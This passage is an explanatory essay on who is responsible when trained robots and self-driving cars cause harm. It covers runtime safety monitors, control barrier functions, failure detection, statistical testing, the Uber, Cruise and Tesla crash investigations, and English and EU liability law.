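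How responsive a robot must be depends on where it works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a service robot in healthcare should respond more to signs of distress than one in a shop. They also point out that people can change the surroundings instead of the machine, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. A hospital whose robot is bad at getting past visitors could send it along a service corridor that visitors don't use.

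Tracing can fail in the hospital as it does in the army. Suppose the supplier's engineer knows that the robot often misses people in dark coats, but assumes that the hospital will keep it off the public wards. The manager who chooses the wards accepts responsibility for the robot, but knows only what is in the brochure. Neither meets the condition. The supplier could fix this by giving the manager the test results and training her to use them, without explaining any of the robot's parameters. However, if the building is unlike any in which the engineers have tested the robot, there may be nobody who can understand the possible effects. If the robot learns in operation, the manager's understanding can also go out of date.

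The person who deploys a robot has a duty to check it first. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot, who should find out before take-off whether the aircraft's collision avoidance system will let him do what he ought to do. They add that designers must not make such checks unduly difficult. A supplier that publishes only one overall collision rate arguably makes them so.

A system can be under meaningful human control and still be bad. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war may meet both conditions for such control, which is why he is to blame. The account also gives no figure for "reliably enough", so two people who agree on a robot's failure rate can still disagree about whether it is under control.

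### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue for replacing the idea of responsibility gaps with that of control gaps, as they first proposed in 2023. They define a responsibility gap as a case where blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. They argue that this is incoherent, because fitting blame implies a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. In their view, apparent gaps are either accidents for which nobody deserves blame or cases where people have overlooked someone whose earlier actions were at fault, such as a negligent engineer. They also reject Sparrow's comparison between an autonomous weapon and a human pilot who would face charges for the same act. They consider a machine that is not a moral agent more like a young child, whose harmful acts create no responsibility gap.

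This argument depends on their definition. Someone can say that an injured visitor deserves an answer that nobody can give, without claiming that anyone has a reason to do the impossible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also criticise "deflationism", their term for attempts to dismiss the responsibility gap as a false problem.

The idea of a control gap is useful even if the argument fails. An agent has a control gap if its actual causal control "falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate". Machines only have to emulate moral control, which means acting as if they responded to moral reasons. A machine has a control gap if it exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home without hitting anyone, but a careful, sober driver who is dazzled by the sun and has an accident does not. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that the acceptable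 risk may be lower for machines than for people.

The people who design, make and regulate a machine have a duty to close its control gaps, which they can do in four ways:

- make the machine a moral agent, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do not take present machines to be;
- give its operators meaningful human control, so that they can step in;
- add safety barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage;
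- restrict where and how people may use it, as when regulators keep drones away from built-up areas.

The first two increase the available control, while the last two reduce how much control is needed. The last two suit trained robots especially well because an engineer can reduce a risk without knowing when it would have led to harm.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks infer blame too quickly from a control gap. They write that a machine's control gap results from a failure by the people behind it, who are in principle to blame. Suppose a robot injures people because it misjudges distances on shiny floors, and no reasonable test would have revealed this. The risk was unacceptable, so there was a control gap, but nobody was careless. Calling the problem a control gap therefore doesn't settle whether anyone must answer for the injuries.

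### A monitor with a fallback

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at almost nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor, watching from another aircraft, called on him to recover. During the instructor's third call, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

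*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with the case of an F-16 fitted with a runtime monitor, a separate program that watches a controller and overrides it when a limit is near. The controller in the F-16 was a human pilot, but the same arrangement works with a trained policy because the monitor needs only the state of the machine and the command it is about to carry out.

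On the corridor robot, a monitor could go through these steps 20 times a second:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates the robot's position and speed after a twentieth of a second of that command.
3. It calculates whether a fallback controller, which only brakes as hard as it can, could still stop the robot short of the nearest obstacle.
4. If it could, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise the fallback brakes at once.

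Suppose the brakes reduce the robot's speed by 1 metre per second every second. From a speed of *v*, it needs *v*² ÷ 2 metres to stop, which is 1.125 metres at 1.5 metres per second. If the policy commands the robot to speed up at the same rate for a twentieth of a second, it will travel 8 centimetres in that time and then need 1.20 metres to stop. The monitor therefore allows the command only if the obstacle is at least 1.28 metres away. Because the monitor checked the previous command in the same way, the robot still has room to brake whenever the monitor rejects a command.

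The monitor has to keep the robot out of states where a collision is unavoidable, even if the robot hasn't hit anything yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed, but nothing can prevent the crash. To keep the robot out of such states, the monitor has to take into account what the fallback can do.

If the calculations are right, the robot never hits a stationary obstacle, even if the policy is chaotic or opaque, or sends random commands. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to verify the monitor again when they change the main controller. Nor do they have to when the controller changes itself. Matthias is right that the maker of a learning machine cannot list everything it will do, but the maker can still rule out some actions.

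The guarantee depends on the model of the robot and its surroundings. If a wet floor halves the braking power, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second that starts braking 1.125 metres from a wall still hits it at about 1.06 metres per second. Engineers can program the monitor for the worst floor they expect, but the robot must then leave 2.25 metres or slow down everywhere. The guarantee also requires that the robot detects the obstacle and that the obstacle stays where it is. A visitor walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.1 metres in the 1.5 seconds the robot takes to stop, and she can walk into it after it has stopped.

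Braking is also not always a safe fallback. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest flying in a safe circle. If a lifting robot stops while holding Tom above his bed, he is still at risk. Its fallback might be to lower him slowly, if the bed is still beneath him.

### Control barrier functions

The monitor interferes as late as possible and then brakes fully, which could knock over whatever the robot is carrying. A control barrier function lets engineers intervene earlier and more gently. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a function *h* of the machine's state *x* that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. If the state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u* under a command *u*, then *h* is a control barrier function if some available command always satisfies

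∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)).

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes. The α on the right is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The simplest choice, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) also uses, is a positive constant multiplied by *h*. The safety margin *h* may then shrink, but the maximum rate at which it may do so falls as *h* gets smaller and is zero when *h* is zero.

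For the corridor robot, let *d* be the distance to a wall, *v* the speed towards it and *a* the strongest braking available. A suitable margin is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop:

*h* = *d* − *v*² ÷ 2*a*.

The distance shrinks at the rate *v*, and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration *u*, so *h* changes at the rate −*v* − *vu* ÷ *a*. Putting this into the inequality and solving for *u* gives

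*u* ≤ *a*(α*h* ÷ *v* − 1).

The table shows the limit for a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with *a* = 1 and α = 1.

| Distance to the wall (m) | Margin *h* (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.875 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.875 | −0.42 |
| 1.125 | 0 | −1 |

A program called a safety filter then chooses the permitted command closest to the policy's command. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 0.5 with four metres to go, the filter changes nothing. At three metres it reduces the acceleration to 0.25, and at two it makes the robot brake gently. Engineers can use α to set how early the filter starts changing commands. With α = 2, for example, the robot could still speed up slightly at two metres.

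The theorem behind this, stated by Ames and colleagues, is that under some smoothness conditions, a machine that starts in a safe state stays in safe states if its commands always satisfy the inequality. They add that the machine will return if noise or an error in the model pushes it slightly outside. But returning requires commands that satisfy the inequality outside the safe states, and this robot has none, because when *h* is negative it would have to brake harder than its brakes allow. Engineers therefore need to keep some distance in reserve. They also need the same accurate model and sensors as for the simple monitor, and a computer fast enough to approximate the continuous control assumed in the theorem.

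The theorem also does not guarantee that the robot will complete its task. Ames and colleagues distinguish safety, which means that bad things do not happen, from liveness, which means that good things eventually do. If someone leaves a bed across the corridor while the robot is carrying a patient's medicine, the robot can wait behind the bed forever without violating the inequality. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies such side effects, including unwanted resting points and endless cycles.

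### Proofs about small networks

Instead of surrounding a policy with written code, engineers can try to prove something about the network itself. This is formal verification. Suppose a very small network computes a speed *v* from the distance *d* to an obstacle:

*k*₁ = max(0, *d* − 0.5), *k*₂ = max(0, *d* − 1.5), *v* = *k*₁ − *k*₂.

The engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 1 for any distance from 0 to 5 metres. Testing cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many distances. They could instead work out a range for each part separately. As *k*₁ lies between 0 and 4.5 and *k*₂ between 0 and 3.5, *v* must lie between −3.5 and 4.5. This range is correct but too wide to prove the limit, because it ignores that both parts depend on the same distance.

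It works better to divide the problem into cases. Each part is either zero or a simple subtraction, so in each case the whole network is a simple formula:

- Up to 0.5 metres, both parts are zero, and so is the speed.
- From 0.5 to 1.5 metres, only *k*₁ is positive. The speed is *d* − 0.5, which is at most 1.
- Beyond 1.5 metres, both are positive and the speed is exactly 1.

This covers every possible distance, so the proof is complete. But each further part of this kind can double the number of cases, so 50 parts could produce about 10¹⁵. Verification programs can rule out many cases together, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network, and nobody can check a model with 3 billion parameters case by case. Hobbs and colleagues mention some notable efforts to verify neural controllers, but say that the controllers' complexity often prevents rigorous guarantees.

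A proof of this kind covers only how the network responds to its inputs. It shows that the robot will command a speed of zero when the measured distance is at most half a metre, but not that it will measure the distance to a glass door correctly. To show that the robot will not crash, engineers also need a model of how it moves. If the input is a camera image, they can't even state the most important requirement, because no one can write down the set of all images that show a child. Unlike a monitor, a proof about a network no longer applies when the parameters change, so engineers would have to repeat it after every update of a policy that learns in operation.

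### What no one can write as a constraint

Each of these methods requires someone to express the goal as a condition on quantities the robot can measure. "Handle a frail person gently" is hard to express this way. Engineers can limit a lifting robot's grip to, say, 60 newtons, and a safety filter can enforce the limit. But the same force may suit one resident, bruise another and frighten a third who doesn't understand what is holding her. A limit low enough to suit every resident may be too low for the robot to lift a person.

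Designers could add a rule that the robot must stop when a resident cries out in pain. Another program, probably also a trained network, would have to recognise the cry. The rule would guarantee that the robot stops when that program reports pain, but nobody could prove that the program detects pain. The rule also doesn't cover other things a good carer does, such as slowing down when someone tenses up and explaining what she is about to do.

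In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) distinguish between proximal and distal reasons. A proximal reason is close to a particular action, such as a reason to brake now. A distal reason is a broader plan or value behind many actions. A self-driving car could brake and merge perfectly and still ignore its passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Human employees learn distal reasons from training and conversation, and a manager can ask them whether they see why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that because this does not work reliably with AI agents, people must state the broader reasons beforehand.

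Nobody can do this completely for gentleness. A care home can still keep the robot away from the frailest residents or have a carer do the parts of the lift that need the most tact.

### Warning signs in the policy

Engineers can also try to detect when a policy is about to fail, even at a task they cannot reduce to constraints. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, reason that if training has taught a policy what to do in a situation, small changes to its parameters should hardly affect its actions. They make four copies of the policy and randomly alter some parameters in each. The original and the copies each output movements for the same observation, and the robot carries out the original's. The more the outputs differ, the higher the uncertainty score. If the average of the last five scores passes a threshold,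 the detector raises an alarm.

For the test on a real arm, the researchers trained π0.5 further on 50 demonstrations of putting a green cup in a box. They set the threshold at the highest score from 20 successful runs with that cup. Then they switched to a black cup and collected 30 successful and 20 failed runs.

| What the detector measures | Ranking score | Balanced accuracy | Average time of alarm (% of run) |
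|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar activations, using a trained predictor (RND) | 0.948 | 0.908 | 60 |
| Disagreement among altered copies (Lee and Har) | 0.862 | 0.825 | 51 |
| Distance from familiar activations (PCA-KMeans) | 0.822 | 0.733 | 51 |
| Spread of repeated action proposals | 0.803 | 0.800 | 48 |
| Spread of proposed gripper positions (ACE) | 0.716 | 0.725 | 33 |

The ranking score, known as AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that set off the alarm and the share of successful runs that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures. A detector that caught 17 of 20 failures and raised false alarms in 6 of 30 successful runs would have a balanced accuracy of 0.825.

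Lee and Har's own method came second, but in 6,000 simulated runs under changed conditions it had the highest average ranking score, 0.866. RND averaged 0.736 and ranged from 0.542 to 0.968 between groups of tasks, so an engineer cannot assume the best detector for one job will be the best for the next. Lee and Har's method also needs tuning. On the real arm, the random changes worked best at a sixth of the size used in simulation, and at three times that best size the detector did worse than guessing. Lee and Har needed ten failed runs to find this out, and on some robots a failed run can injure someone.

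The method guarantees that the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% in a successful run like those used to set the threshold. The guarantee does not cover the black cup or limit how many failures the detector misses. Lee and Har also scored recordings, so no detector in this test stopped the arm. In failed runs that triggered an alarm, it came about halfway through on average. That may be early enough to save a cup, but there may be much less time to stop a robot moving towards a visitor.

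### Three thousand trips without a failure

Suppose the company simply tests the complete robot, with its monitor and detector, and it makes 3,000 trips without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trips are independent, the chance of such a result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would finish without a failure. The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trips.

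If 10,000 robots each make 20 trips a day, a limit of 0.1% is compatible with as many as 200 failures daily. To show that its robots injure at most one person per 100,000 hours, the company would need about 300,000 hours without an injury, or 150 robots working for a year. Robots that injured exactly one person per 100,000 hours would cause three injuries on average in that time, so the company can count on passing this test only if its robots are much safer than the limit. Hobbs and colleagues cite a standard for commercial aircraft of one catastrophic event in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate such a rate, the fleet of 10,000 robots would have to run for 150 years without an accident.

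The trips also have to be independent. If the 3,000 trips took place on only 30 wards, and a robot either copes with a ward or does not, the company has only 30 independent observations. The limit is then about 9.5% rather than 0.1%. As with any test record, the limit applies only to the policy the company tested and to conditions like those in the tests.

A monitor makes testing easier because engineers can test its assumptions separately. They can measure how far the robot travels before it stops on a wet floor, and how often it fails to detect a person. Both measurements are simpler than predicting how the policy will act in every situation, and the stopping distance does not change when the policy does. If a trained network detects the people, however, the network's error rate limits how reliable the monitor's guarantee is.

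### Whether a supervisor can step in

A nurse who watches the robot and can stop it may still act too late, although many people would feel safer with her there. If she needs a second and a half to notice a problem and press the button, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 2.25 metres before it begins to brake. The instructor in Arizona knew exactly what was wrong and what the student had to do, but he could only radio the student and could not control the aircraft himself.

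Baum and colleagues describe monitoring as the part of supervision that people find hardest to keep up, because attention drifts and unusual events come to seem normal. They write about software agents, but a nurse who watches a hospital robot make hundreds of uneventful trips has the same problem. If she had to approve each action, the hospital would gain little from the robot.

An automatic detector could call her only when something seems wrong. Suppose one trip in a hundred fails, and the detector catches 85% of failures but raises a false alarm on 20% of successful trips. In 1,000 trips, she will get about 8 or 9 real alarms and 198 false ones. After a week, she may well stop hurrying to respond. She may also not know what to do when an alarm is real. Stopping a delivery robot takes little knowledge, but if a lifting robot misbehaves while holding Tom, pressing the stop button might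 be the wrong choice.

The objection therefore succeeds against the view that a person with a stop button is enough to keep a robot under control. It does not refute Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who also reject that view. They argue that control can come from people who chose the robot's limits earlier, as long as those people understood the robot and knew they would have to answer for it.

Baum and colleagues propose that, before the system starts, the person in charge should set its rules and limits and the conditions under which it must call a human. Afterwards she reads the logs and revises the rules. For the corridor robot, she might leave emergency stops to the monitor and have the robot call a nurse when something has blocked its way for two minutes, since the nurse would then have time to come and look. This arrangement cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of, although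 the logs may reveal some before they injure anyone. Like Kiener, Baum and colleagues hold that the person who sets the terms must answer for the outcome even if she is not at fault. Baum and colleagues' reason is that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

A hospital can also misuse a supervisor by appointing her mainly to have someone to blame. If she has neither the time to prevent a collision nor the knowledge to foresee it, she does not control the robot, even if that is her job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible without the right kind of control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Whether a supervisor has that control matters in practice to anyone paid to watch a machine, such as the backup driver in the fatal Uber crash of 2018.

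## How investigators, courts and regulators have assigned responsibility

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates such accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame. Its investigators had the car's logs and video, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an almost second-by-second account.

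### Six seconds in Tempe

The car's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. The NTSB mentions machine learning only as a general feature of such systems, but engineers usually train the classifier. The software then used rules set by the designers to predict where the object would go, and planned the car's path accordingly.

| Seconds before impact | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
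|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

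The software never classified her as a pedestrian. That alone need not have killed her, because the sensors kept detecting her and her successive positions showed something crossing the road. But whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions. It also treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along it. It was not designed to assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing, though it could predict a crossing if it kept classifying someone as a pedestrian. The changing classifications were therefore dangerous mainly because of the rules the software applied to them.

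After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not warn the driver when that second began. If the braking the software allowed could no longer prevent a crash, the car would only slow gradually and sound an alert. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

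The one-second delay was a bad rule, but the software's failure to keep track of where Herzberg had been mattered much more. When the radar first detected her, the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 98 metres. By the time the software registered an emergency, only about 22 metres were left. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had responded instantly. But Uber had also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Under those limits, removing the delay would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

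The investigators could work out this sequence without explaining why the classifier kept changing its output. They also had evidence from outside the software. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference. The research organisation Thatcham drove a standard Volvo of the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

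### The driver, the company and the prosecutors

Vasquez's phone records showed that she had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone, LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard. In a test four nights later, a police officer driving towards the site could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, which is about ten seconds at 45 mph. (He was driving at 5 mph and knew someone was there, so this is a generous estimate.)

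The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It listed Uber's failure to deal with this complacency among the contributing factors. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, partly to run more cars. Managers could watch videos of the drivers but seldom did. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy and dismissed nine of them.

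Uber also had good reason to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its drivers had encountered jaywalkers, and its driver training included dummies that stepped into the road. Nobody could have predicted that a woman with a bicycle would cross there at 9:58 that night, but Uber had trained its drivers for this kind of danger, and its software handled it badly.

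Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county's attorney, Polk. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She gave no reasons, so the letter does not show whether the software's unpredictability affected her decision. She sent the driver's case back to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal.

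The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator whom people blame for the failure of an automated system, even though the operator had little control over it. The description only partly fits Vasquez. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone can be expected to respond instantly, but Vasquez had several seconds and a clear view, and she could have stopped the car by pressing the brake. It was reasonable to blame her, but prosecutors charged no one else, although others had decided that she would sit there alone, that the Volvo's own automatic braking would be off and that the software would give her no warning. Her lawyer told the judge that a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one person in the car.

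The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. The state had no safety approval process for such tests, and a company that kept a person in the car did not have to file a statement.

### A collision with nobody at the wheel

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked too late, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

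In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. A trained component predicted that the woman would be out of the taxi's lane by the time it arrived, so the taxi kept accelerating while she crossed in front of it. She did leave the lane in time, but then stopped in the next one, in front of a Nissan. The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the taxi's software did not take this into account. The software lost track of her about a second after the Nissan hit her. Braking immediately when she entered the taxi's lane would have avoided hitting her, but the software sent the brake command about half a second later.

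The software then registered the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to pull over after one. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so both had presumably worked as built. A camera on the taxi's left side showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed permission from remote staff before it moved again. The staff connected within about five seconds, but by then the taxi was already moving.

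Opacity did not prevent an explanation here either. Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation reconstructed nearly every detail except what the remote staff had seen, so the largest remaining gap concerned people, not the software. The public could learn less because Cruise heavily redacted Exponent's analysis before releasing it, as Stanford CIS (2024) complained. Such secrecy can leave an injured person knowing as little as an unreadable network would, but a court can order a company to hand over its files.

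No one in the taxi could be held responsible, and officials penalized the company, mostly for what its staff had told them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, in the department's view, the company had not disclosed the dragging. Federal prosecutors criminally charged Cruise for leaving the dragging out of a report to the federal regulator, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. They deferred the case in return for Cruise's agreement to pay $500,000 and be supervised for three years. The state's utilities regulator fined the company another $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

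*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a news article reporting that the injured woman received more than $8 million. This was far more than the fines, but a settlement does not establish who was at fault. The people who had decided that the taxi could move again without human approval had the most control over the dragging. The fines and the criminal charge did not address that decision.

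### A jury divides the blame

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The injured man and Benavides's family sued Tesla. McGee settled with them before the trial. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, as Particle.news' *U.S. Judge Upholds $243 Million Verdict Against Tesla in 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than to cover a loss. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury decided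 that the way Tesla had designed and introduced Autopilot had encouraged drivers to stop paying attention.

That finding does not depend on why Autopilot failed to stop the car. Tesla did, however, dispute how a specialist had extracted the crash data that the plaintiffs relied on, according to Hoodline (2026).

Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla blames the driver and has appealed. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, filed a brief asking the appeal court to set the verdict aside. If the verdict stands, it will be a clear case of a court holding responsible both McGee, the inattentive driver who had control of the car, and Tesla, which controlled how easily a driver could stop watching the road.

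Prosecutors have been more willing to charge drivers. In California they charged another Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter after his car ran a red light on Autopilot in 2019 and two people died. LAist describes it as probably the first felony case against someone using a partly automated driving system.

### Why these cases may be unusually easy

Three crashes are a small sample, and investigators had exceptionally good records of two of them. Uber's car had a camera pointing at the driver, and Cruise's log recorded events to the hundredth of a second. A hospital's delivery robot may not keep comparable records, and few hospitals could pay for an investigation like Exponent's. Accidents that are poorly recorded or cause only minor injuries rarely lead to a public report.

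Also, only part of Uber's software was trained. Crash investigators could see "bicycle" in the log at 2.6 seconds before impact and "unknown" at 1.5 because one part of the software passed a label to another. A vision-language-action model trained end to end may not produce such labels, and its log might contain only camera images and motor commands, with no readable steps between them. Investigators with a copy of the policy as it was at the time of the accident could still rerun it with the bicycle removed from the images, but they would have no written rule to identify as the mistake.

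The cases therefore show that investigators can sometimes find the cause of an accident involving a trained component. They are weak evidence about controllers trained end to end, because none of the three crashes is known to have involved one.

### Foreseeability in negligence law

English courts use foreseeability at two points in negligence cases. A defendant has to guard against a risk only if a reasonable person would have foreseen it and thought it worth guarding against. If the defendant fails to guard against such a risk, the claimant can recover only for a kind of harm that was foreseeable.

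In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a ball out of a cricket club's ground and struck a woman in the road. Balls had left the ground about six times in thirty years, so the club could foresee that it might happen again. The House of Lords still found no negligence, because the chance of hitting anyone was so small. The judges relied on that likelihood, and nobody suggested that the club had to predict the particular stroke.

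In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in, the vapour exploded and an eight-year-old boy was badly burned. The House of Lords held that it was enough for liability that burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. On this approach, a hospital visitor injured by the corridor robot does not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the exact error in the policy, because it is enough that a moving robot might foreseeably run into someone.

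Reed, Austria and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), which is mainly about software agents in regulated businesses. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who suggests that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. They conclude that it may become increasingly unworkable to hold people responsible on the basis that they can foresee and control what an AI system does.

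For robots, this seems too strong as a claim about the kind of harm, for the same reason that the boy in *Hughes* won. It is more convincing as a claim about precautions. A claimant has to show what the defendant should have done differently, which is hard if she cannot find out what went wrong. In the Uber case, a claimant could easily have pointed to an obvious precaution, which was keeping the second driver. But if a robot misjudges distances on a new kind of shiny floor, and no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, the claim may fail.

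Reed and colleagues also point out that knowledge of a model's limits and its use is spread across the supply chain, which is the legal counterpart of a failure of tracing. They would keep the main responsibility on the regulated user but give developers and others a share based on their knowledge and control. They note that regulators of self-driving vehicles tend to rely on testing before use. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 in effect provides for a driving test for the vehicle.

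### Product liability in the European Union

European Union law makes manufacturers strictly liable, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 updates these rules and expressly counts software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, while the 1985 directive still governs claims about older products.

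A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Article 7 tells courts to take into account the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. The preamble explains that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias's lift company could hardly have relied on the argument that its system had changed its own parameters since installation. (The lost meeting would not count, since the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not a missed business opportunity.)

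Manufacturers have traditionally been able to defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. Under Article 11, they lose this defence if the defect comes from software, including an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and the product is still within their control. A manufacturer that can still send updates has such control.

Manufacturers still have another defence if nobody, not just the company itself, could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A company could not rely on it merely by saying that the robot's individual actions are unpredictable, because the robot's collision rate might have revealed the defect. The company would have a better chance with an unlisted failure like the one on shiny floors.

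Opacity helps the claimant only under certain conditions. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Suppose the company complies and hands over three billion parameters. Under Article 10, the court must then presume a defect, a causal link or both if two things are true:

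- proving them would be excessively difficult for her, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity;
- she has shown that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and says that she need not explain how the AI system works to show that she faces the difficulty. But she cannot win just by showing that the robot contains a neural network. She must also show that a defect is likely. A bruise alone would not show this, but proof that the robot drove into three people that week probably would. The company can still rebut the presumption.

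This is close to the presumption that Hilbert wants American courts to adopt, except that the company cannot rebut it merely by showing that it took care, because liability is strict. The European Commission proposed similar help for claimants who must prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Machines that change their own safety functions

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery sets requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a machine, and it explicitly covers machinery with "self-evolving" behaviour. It replaces a 2006 directive, and most of it applies from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January).

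The strictest procedure covers safety components with fully or partly self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers cannot certify these systems without an independent body. If the corridor robot's emergency stop depends on a network that keeps learning to recognise people, that network needs outside assessment. If a written monitor with a fixed distance sensor stops the robot and only its route planning keeps learning, the requirement probably does not apply. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep safety functions separate from components that learn.

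The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The word most naturally describes learning in operation, so it is unclear whether a frozen network counts.

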